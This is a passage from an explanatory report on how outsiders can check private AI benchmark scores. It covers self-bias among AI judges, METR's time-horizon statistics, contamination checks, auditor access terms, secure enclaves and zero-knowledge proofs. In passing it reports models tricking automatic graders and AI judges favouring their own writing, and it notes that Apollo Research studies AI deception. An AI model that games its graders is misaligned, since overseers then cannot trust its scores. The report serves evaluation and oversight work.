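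### Keepers who sell training data

The business interests of the organisation that runs a private benchmark can also bias its scores. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also grading their models. Such a firm has a reason to favour tests on which its customers do well. The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mostly unpublished mathematics benchmark, raised similar doubts.

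Even an honest data vendor might favour its customers by accident. If the same experts write training examples and grade the test, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary firms, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as one firm's experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other's. They chose these models because Chatbot Arena rated them almost equally.

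Each firm answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained two copies of a Mistral model, one on each firm's answers, and gave both copies 805 new questions. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better. Each judge's reported totals add up to 803.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
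| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge voted more often than the other for the copy trained on its own answers. Bansal and Maini measure this "self-bias" as the difference between the two judges' votes for a copy, divided by their total votes for it. It is 12.9% for GPT-4o, (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), and 10.5% for Claude, (489 − 396) / (489 + 396). On a chess-style rating scale, Claude's votes put its own copy 81 points ahead, while GPT-4o's votes put its own only seven points ahead.

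The two percentages, 12.9% and 10.5%, describe the same difference of 93 votes, which is too large to put down to chance. Every vote that a judge doesn't give to one copy goes to the other, so the difference has to be the same for both. The percentages differ only because one copy received more votes in total. Bansal and Maini suggest that the gap between them may reflect differences between the judges, but the calculation cannot show that. Without a neutral third judge, it also cannot show whether GPT-4o, Claude or both were biased.

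The simulation used AI models in place of people, and other research has found that AI judges recognise and favour their own writing. Human experts in a large firm would probably vary more in taste. On the other hand, Bansal and Maini deliberately tested a mild case, in which both firms acted in good faith and kept their test questions out of the training data they sold. They also say they do not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Their experiment shows one way a private leaderboard could become biased, but it does not reliably estimate how biased any real one is.

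The risk depends on how the benchmark's keeper grades. Taste matters when a judge compares two essays, but much less when automatic tests decide whether a program works. For research-engineering tasks, a vendor that sells training data could grade every program fairly and still help its customers by testing the kinds of work its data covers.

### What keepers can do about it

Keepers can address most of these problems, and several already do. The simplest method is to limit how much developers can learn from scores. Kaggle restricts how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) recommended larger hidden sets, one for interim scores and another for the final result, and the organisers adopted this for the second version of the puzzles. A separate final set protects against both repeated submission and lucky selection, provided the keeper uses it only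 once per developer.

Replacing tasks regularly helps for the same reason, and also limits the damage if a developer has kept its logs. Akhtar and colleagues recommend both rotating hidden tasks and using larger tests. A keeper who can produce only a few new research-engineering tasks may have to choose between adding them to the test and replacing old ones.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at once, so that developers can't choose among private results. Arena has accepted only part of this. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough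 new votes arrive. Arena says the same rules apply to every company and that large ones enter more versions because they build more. Equal rules prevent favouritism, but a company with 27 versions to enter still gets more chances than a company with one.

To address conflicts of interest, Bansal and Maini propose that keepers publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" naming their business ties to the companies they grade. They also suggest separating the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests, as financial firms do with departments whose interests conflict. Readers of such a statement would know when to be cautious, but not how far a score is off. Separating the staff addresses the cause of the conflict, though outsiders would have trouble confirming that a vendor had done it.

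A company that tests its own models has no outside keeper to impose these limits. Without revealing any tasks, it could still set aside 50 of its 150 for a single final run and report how many versions and scaffolds it had tried on the other 100. The final score would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and readers would have to trust that the company had run those 50 tasks only once.

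## Publishing the design and the results without the tasks

The keeper of a private benchmark can publish a good deal about it without releasing its tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing everything about the design and keeping the content secret. METR, a research non-profit, withholds most of its tasks but releases its analysis code and a record of which tasks each model passed or failed. Statisticians and bloggers have used this material to recalculate METR's best-known measurements, which shows roughly how much outsiders can check without reading the tasks.

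### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues assume that public tasks soon measure memory as well as ability. Their example is GPT-4, which solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. They want to hide the tasks to prevent this and to discourage gaming by making tests unpredictable. Both benefits depend on upkeep, so they expect the people who maintain a benchmark to rotate tasks, write new ones or limit how often models are exposed to them.

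Their proposal also assumes that people can trust a test they cannot read if they know what it is meant to measure, how its makers built it and what evidence supports it. Without that information, a test labelled as a measure of general intelligence might mostly measure programming or recall, and outsiders would not notice. This is a good argument that publishing the design is necessary, but a weaker argument that it is sufficient, because people have other reasons to trust two of their main examples. SAT scores can be checked against university grades, and NIST, which runs the face recognition tests, is a neutral institution.

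Finally, the proposal assumes that keepers can separate design from content, which Truong and colleagues find hard to do themselves. They classify the formula that turns answers into an overall score as content, and fault Chatbot Arena for publishing its formula because developers can optimise for it. Yet they also list scoring methods among the things a keeper should disclose. Whether the formula is published matters because a mistake in it can distort every score.

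Truong and colleagues discuss objections from both sides. Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark may conceal bias, weakens oversight by other researchers and favours whoever has privileged access. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, comes close to their ideal. Its makers publish the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring programs, but withhold some medical questions to protect patients. Advocates of full secrecy argue that protecting the test matters more than letting others reproduce the score, and that any transparency encourages gaming.

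Truong and colleagues reply that publishing a benchmark's design while keeping its tasks private meets the concerns of both the advocates of secrecy and the advocates of openness. This is true only if the published design gives developers little help and outsiders can find bias and error without the tasks. METR's release provides evidence on both points.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

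To find how long tasks take, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow attempt distorts less. METR then runs the model about six times on each task, checks for runs in which the model tricked the grader, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

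p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. With h = 120 minutes and β = 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

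A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

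In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The new set has 66 very short tasks that METR wrote itself (SWAA), 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five long research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. In a March review of its statistics, METR (2026) counted 34 tasks (15%) whose text and solutions are public. The public tasks don't represent the withheld ones well, since they include all five RE-Bench tasks but only one of the 66 short ones.

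The horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Many people extend this trend to forecast when AI will complete projects that take a person a month. The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

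### What outsiders found in the data

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that all the models share:

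log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is a particular model's ability. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian also predicted results on families of tasks that they had left out of the fitting. Their method was more accurate than a version of METR's on all 12 measures they used. The largest changes were for six models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% margins. METR (2026) had already listed the need for a more flexible curve among its method's limitations in January. METR tried fitting a separate flexible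 curve to each model, but this did no better than the simpler method. The outside researchers improved on that attempt by sharing one curve among all the models.

They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's figures therefore seem to track overall ability well, even where the lengths of time are wrong.

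METR treats the human times as exact. In another recalculation, a pseudonymous November post titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

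The trend is less affected by measurement errors than the horizons are, because many of the errors cancel. If every human completion time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but horizons still take the same number of months to double. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the released data and asked METR for more data.

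The doubling time also depends on how a horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it by the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that horizons doubled every 1.9 months instead of the 6.8 months under METR's definition. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves that matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Both results are reasons to distrust a forecast based on extending a single trend line, though neither means that METR miscalculated.

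Some questions remain open even with the result of every run. Several analysts had inferred from METR's curves that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot support this inference. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only 10% for a hard one. It will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk within each task never changes. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish falling risk within tasks from a mix of easy and hard tasks, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the released data. Zhao concludes that answering the question requires experiments with several lengths of the same task.

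METR has also corrected its own statistics. Until March 2026 its software penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR. Because the code and results are public, anyone can repeat the calculation with and without the penalty. This is a good reason to publish the scoring formula as part of the design.

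Per-task results would also help people interpret the company's 62% score, because the overall score doesn't show whether results on different tasks are related. Suppose the per-task results showed that the 150 tasks were 30 families of five close variants, and that the model nearly always passed or failed a whole family. The company would in effect have run about 30 tests, so the margin of error would be about 17 points either way instead of eight.

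### A re-run on the fully private tasks

METR labels each HCAST task by how much of it is available online, which lets outsiders look for signs of contamination. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* uses these labels to compare forecasts of when models will complete month-long tasks. The forecast date was before 2030 using all the tasks in the original version, but moved to mid-2039 using only the HCAST tasks that METR had labelled fully private.

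This suggested that leaked tasks were responsible for much of the trend, but METR researchers replied that the filter had also removed the easiest tasks. Only 32 of the 170 tasks remained, all of them too hard for models older than GPT-4, so the trend now covered two years of models instead of six. They estimated that having fewer tasks made the margin of error 2.3 times as wide and that the shorter period then tripled it, making it nearly seven times as wide in total.

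The contributor had also left out METR's own short tasks, which METR had kept almost entirely private. Restoring them moved the forecast to mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks, and the contributor corrected the post. The corrected result is mildly reassuring about contamination, although a sizeable effect could still go undetected in a sample this small. The release worked well here because an outsider could raise a serious doubt and METR could answer it with numbers that both sides had.

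### Training for the published categories

Companies can also learn what to practise from published descriptions. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the horizons of leading models were between one and four hours throughout 2025, and that METR then had just 14 tasks in that range. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task's topic. Most of the tasks near this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and a company could easily hire a data vendor to produce similar ones. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises a model's success rate in the range by about seven percentage points.

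Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four, and its horizon was 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons, in which case the horizon partly reflected that choice.

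The post neither claims nor gives direct evidence that any company trained its models for METR's test. Companies have commercial reasons to teach models both skills, and could raise the models' time horizons without meaning to. METR staff replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend, which answers the post's separate complaint about the formula but not its concern about categories. A researcher behind the original measurements agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people misread time horizons.

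The descriptions that help outsiders judge whether the tasks resemble real engineering also help developers prepare for them, which is a problem for the proposal from Truong and colleagues. A keeper can reduce the problem by writing many tasks in each category and publishing only broad categories until it retires the tasks. Per-task results also help, because outsiders can see whether a model's improvement comes from a single category. If a model has learned to win cybersecurity contests, its score on them is correct, but that score does not measure software engineering ability in general.

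### What pass-or-fail records leave out

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that the time humans take is a meaningful, well-measured property of each task. Anyone who has only pass-or-fail records must make similar assumptions, because they cannot tell from the records whether a task is broken or hard.

METR found many faults by reviewing the tasks themselves. For version 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the set in total, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily trick the grader. It also added 73 tasks. After these changes, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's recalculation.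 Random variation and a slightly different selection of models account for some of this, but the choice of tasks clearly matters more than many of the statistical choices that outsiders can examine.

The human times also have weaknesses that are hard to see from outside. METR measured people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. For the HCAST contributor's own task, METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version. The contributor noticed, but it took someone who knew the task to recognise that the figures were the wrong way round. METR had relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired, and both were paid more if the number was higher. The contributor trusts that the tester was honest, and leaving out all the estimated tasks barely changed the forecast.

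Outsiders also have to accept METR's grading. Its staff review suspicious runs and change some verdicts before they analyse the results, so a recorded pass depends partly on their judgement of whether the model cheated. Automatic grading may also be too lenient. METR reports that models do substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it, which nobody could have discovered from a table of automatic passes.

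Leaked answers are the hardest problem to check without the tasks, because per-task results can suggest a leak but can't show whether one occurred. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own labels to argue that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in the original measurements. The labels also reflect only what METR knows. A contributor could have posted the ideas behind a "fully private" task elsewhere, and METR would probably never have found out.

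When METR left the public tasks out of its calculation, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed.

Contamination could explain that, but so could a real improvement on this kind of task. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. An outsider with the same records could reproduce the 40% drop exactly, but finding its cause would require questioning the model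 about the tasks or searching Anthropic's training data.

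## Checks by auditors, secure hardware and cryptography

Outsiders can recalculate a score from per-task results, but they have to trust that the results are real. Several methods allow further checks without publishing the tasks, though each still requires some trust. The company can seal the tasks before the test, let an auditor read them, run the test on hardware that hides the tasks and the model from everyone, or prove mathematically which model gave the answers.

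### Sealing the tasks before the test

The cheapest method is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file and published to prove later that nobody has changed the file. A program called a hash function computes the string. Changing a single space in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box. The recipient cannot see inside, and the sender can no longer change the contents.

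The company with 150 research-engineering tasks could use commitments like this:

1. Before testing the model, the company adds a long random string to each task file, so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents, and computes the fingerprint. It does the same for the grader, the scaffold and a page of rules that states the number of attempts per task.
2. It publishes all 153 fingerprints, with the date.
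3. It runs the test and announces that the model solved 93 of the 150 tasks.
4. When it retires the benchmark, it publishes the files, including the random strings. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprints and compare them.

This would expose a company that changed the test after seeing the results. Suppose the model attempted 200 tasks and solved 93 (46.5%). The company could drop 50 of the tasks the model failed and report 93 out of 150, or 62%. If the company had published 200 task fingerprints beforehand, readers would ask about the missing 50. They could also tell if the company had made the grader more lenient after seeing which solutions failed.

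Commitments take almost no effort to make, and they reveal only how many tasks there are. But they don't show what the company did between sealing the tasks and announcing the result. The company could invent the 93 passes, train the model on the sealed tasks, or run the test 27 times and report the best result. It could also publish several sets of fingerprints and later open only the set on which its model did well. Readers can't check anything until the company opens the files, so it should announce in advance when it will open them.

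### Having an auditor read the tasks

An auditor can check much more by reading the tasks, rerunning the model and searching the training data. METR, for example, had to rely partly on Anthropic's word that Claude Opus 4.6 had not trained on METR's public tasks, a claim that an auditor with access to the training data could have checked.

Auditors can check a benchmark without reading every task. Rajore and colleagues describe one procedure in which the keeper commits to each task separately, the auditor picks some at random, and the keeper opens only those. The keeper cannot swap a bad task for a better one after the auditor has picked it. If at least 5% of a large benchmark is faulty, a random sample of 100 tasks has at most about a 0.6% chance of missing every faulty one.

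The company's benchmark is smaller, so the auditor would need to see a larger share of it. If 45 of the 150 tasks were faulty, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty task about 97% of the time. But to be 95% confident that fewer than eight of the 150 are faulty, the auditor would have to read 46 tasks and find nothing wrong. Large tests rarely meet that standard, so estimating the fault rate would usually be more useful. An auditor who found 14 faulty tasks among the 46 could put the rate at about 30%, give or take 11 percentage points.

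These calculations assume that the auditor recognises a faulty task, which takes expertise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Auditors also have to keep the tasks safe, because each auditor that a keeper admits is another organisation from which the tasks could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

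### The terms companies set for auditors

How much an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. These evaluators mainly assess safety, but a company could apply similar terms to an auditor checking a benchmark score.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it cannot release all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

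METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. For that review, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers can use such a statement to identify which conclusions they have to take on trust, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

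Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

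In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

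*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many records of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part.

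Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. If the company in the example imposed the same terms and had not yet released its model, the auditor could not publish anything about the 62% score.

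Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under this rule, if an engineer told an auditor that the team had run the 150 tasks 27 times before announcing a score, the auditor could not report it on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

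OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but when the problem is an inflated benchmark score, a delay mostly lets the company keep advertising it.

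Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on auditors' opaque judgement at all, arguing that the science of AI risk is too immature for auditing to work well and that companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. The objection applies less to benchmarks, because a score such as "93 out of 150" is a structured claim. An auditor could state how many tasks they read, how many were faulty, and how many the model passed when they reran them. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's honesty and competence, but they could tell exactly what the auditor had checked.

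### How a secure enclave works

An auditor who tests a closed model usually has to send the tasks to the developer's computers. A secure enclave is hardware meant to avoid this by running a program on encrypted data that the machine's operator cannot read. The benchmark's keeper can put its tasks into the enclave, and the developer can put in the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), without either seeing what the other supplied.

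Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to run a test this way:

1. One party, usually by renting a machine from a cloud provider, starts an enclave. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its fingerprint. Engineers call this step measurement.
2. The parties work out what the fingerprints should be. They can do this if the software has a reproducible build, meaning that everyone who builds it from the public source code gets exactly the same file. Without one, they could tell that the software had not changed but not what it did.
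3. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement saying exactly which software it is running. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the statement is new, and that the fingerprints match the expected ones.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the keeper uploads the tasks and the grading code. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
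5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they agreed on. When it shuts down, it destroys the key that protected its memory.

Reviewing the code is difficult because it may contain trade secrets. But if the keeper approves a program without reading it, the program might copy the tasks and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out its secret passages, while software confirms that those passages use only approved operations. The software would allow adding two tables of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection. The keeper then knows that the hidden code can't send the tasks anywhere, even without knowing exactly what it calculates.

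This arrangement depends on the chip. The chip signs attestations using secret numbers built in by its manufacturer, which publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature. If those numbers leak, an attacker could forge an attestation. The chip's lowest-level software is also closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to work together to defeat an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on this kind of hardware, so users also have to trust that the manufacturer has fixed the known weaknesses and that nobody is exploiting an unknown one.

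### The double-blind pilot

Trask and colleagues tried this procedure on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from Google DeepMind. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed them before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The researchers used an enclave on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute supplied private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

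The paper describes this as the first time an enclave has protected one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark together. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried an earlier version with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute. That trial ran GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a biology dataset, so it showed that the software worked, but with little at risk for either side.

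The 2026 pilot did not meet all the conditions of its design. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because each requires a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

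These limits matter more because Google owned the model, rented out the machine and vouched for the software on it. The argument that a cloud provider would have to collude with a chip maker is less reassuring when the provider is also the company the keeper wants to hide the tasks from. Even so, the prompts were better protected than in an ordinary test, where the developer receives them as readable text. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would remove much of the remaining dependence on Google.

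Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, rather than the hardware, whose computing overhead they put at less than 5%. Larger models will be harder because they need many linked chips, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to such clusters.

Research-engineering tasks would also be harder to run on protected hardware than safety prompts, which need only a written answer. A model doing research engineering writes programs, runs them for hours and may need several chips to train a model of its own. All of that work would have to stay inside the protected hardware, because sending the files to an outside computer could expose the task. The model also could not search the web freely, since its searches might reveal what it was working on.

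### Earlier designs and what they cost

TRUCE, an earlier system from Microsoft Research India, lets the model's developer and the keeper of the tasks choose whom to trust. They can trust the developer not to keep the tasks, the keeper to run an open model honestly, or a third party to hold both the model and the tasks. If they trust nobody, they can use an enclave or a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation. With this method, each side keeps its data on its own computer, and the two computers calculate the score by exchanging scrambled messages.

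Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead using public models and datasets. The table gives their figures for the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 on 5,153 test items.

| Method | Time per item | Compared with a trusted third party |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | – |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | About 1% slower |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 230 times slower |

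The multi-party method also sent about 199 terabytes of data between the two computers, or roughly 39 gigabytes per item. It requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret. The most efficient versions protect the data from a curious participant only if that participant follows the procedure. An enclave is therefore more practical for a closed model.

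Attestable Audits, a prototype from the University of Cambridge, lets customers check that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested, which TRUCE and the double-blind pilot do not. An enclave signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the grading code, and publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the same fingerprint and signs the answer.

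The prototype was slow because it used enclaves on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on an AI chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from the slower processors. The double-blind pilot used an AI chip with a built-in enclave, so a similar audit would cost less today.

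The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, while the full version scored 58.9% on the AI chip. A customer who relied on that audit would have a genuine score for the compressed model rather than the full one.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several hardware makers, so that readers depend less on one maker and can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to produce but increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks into any one enclave gets the tasks and the model. The public log can show that an audit took place, but not how many times the company ran the tasks privately beforehand.

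### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that it came from those weights. To produce the proof, the developer's computer turns the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations. The recipient checks them with a small number of random tests that a false answer would almost certainly fail. The recipient never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

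Producing the proof is slow because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and the proof has to cover all of them. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best available method as thousands of times slower than running the model normally, which made it infeasible for large models.

Such proofs now take far less computing. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system built with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its results on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving an answer took about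 72 times as much computing per chip as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

That is still too expensive for everyday use, since a developer that needs 1,000 chips to serve its customers would need about 72,000 more to prove every answer. Proving the answers from a single test is more practical. If the model processed a million tokens on each of the company's 150 tasks, FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, would need about 16 days on one chip, or less than a day on 20. This estimate is rough because the published figures are for short requests, and a model working on a long project has far more text in its context.

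FlashProve would let outsiders check that the model they tested was the one in the commitment, which would help if they worry that a developer has changed a model without changing its name. It would not hide the tasks from the developer, who runs the model and produces the proof and therefore sees every prompt. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the recipient learns nothing about the weights. A keeper who wants to hide tasks from a developer still needs an enclave or a copy of the model.

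A proof about the model's answers also covers only part of a research-engineering score, because the model's programs still have to run and the grader has to judge the results. Proving those steps as well would mean proving that arbitrary software ran correctly, including any training runs the model started, which would take much more computation. The mathematics also has to match the program that people use. Anthropic's team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system.

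### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if the company overcame all these difficulties and proved that a particular model had solved 93 of 150 sealed tasks according to a sealed grader, that would establish only what happened in the test, not whether the grader was right. One test in SWE-Bench Pro wrongly required an extra space. An enclave would run such a test exactly as written, reject a correct solution without the space and sign the result.

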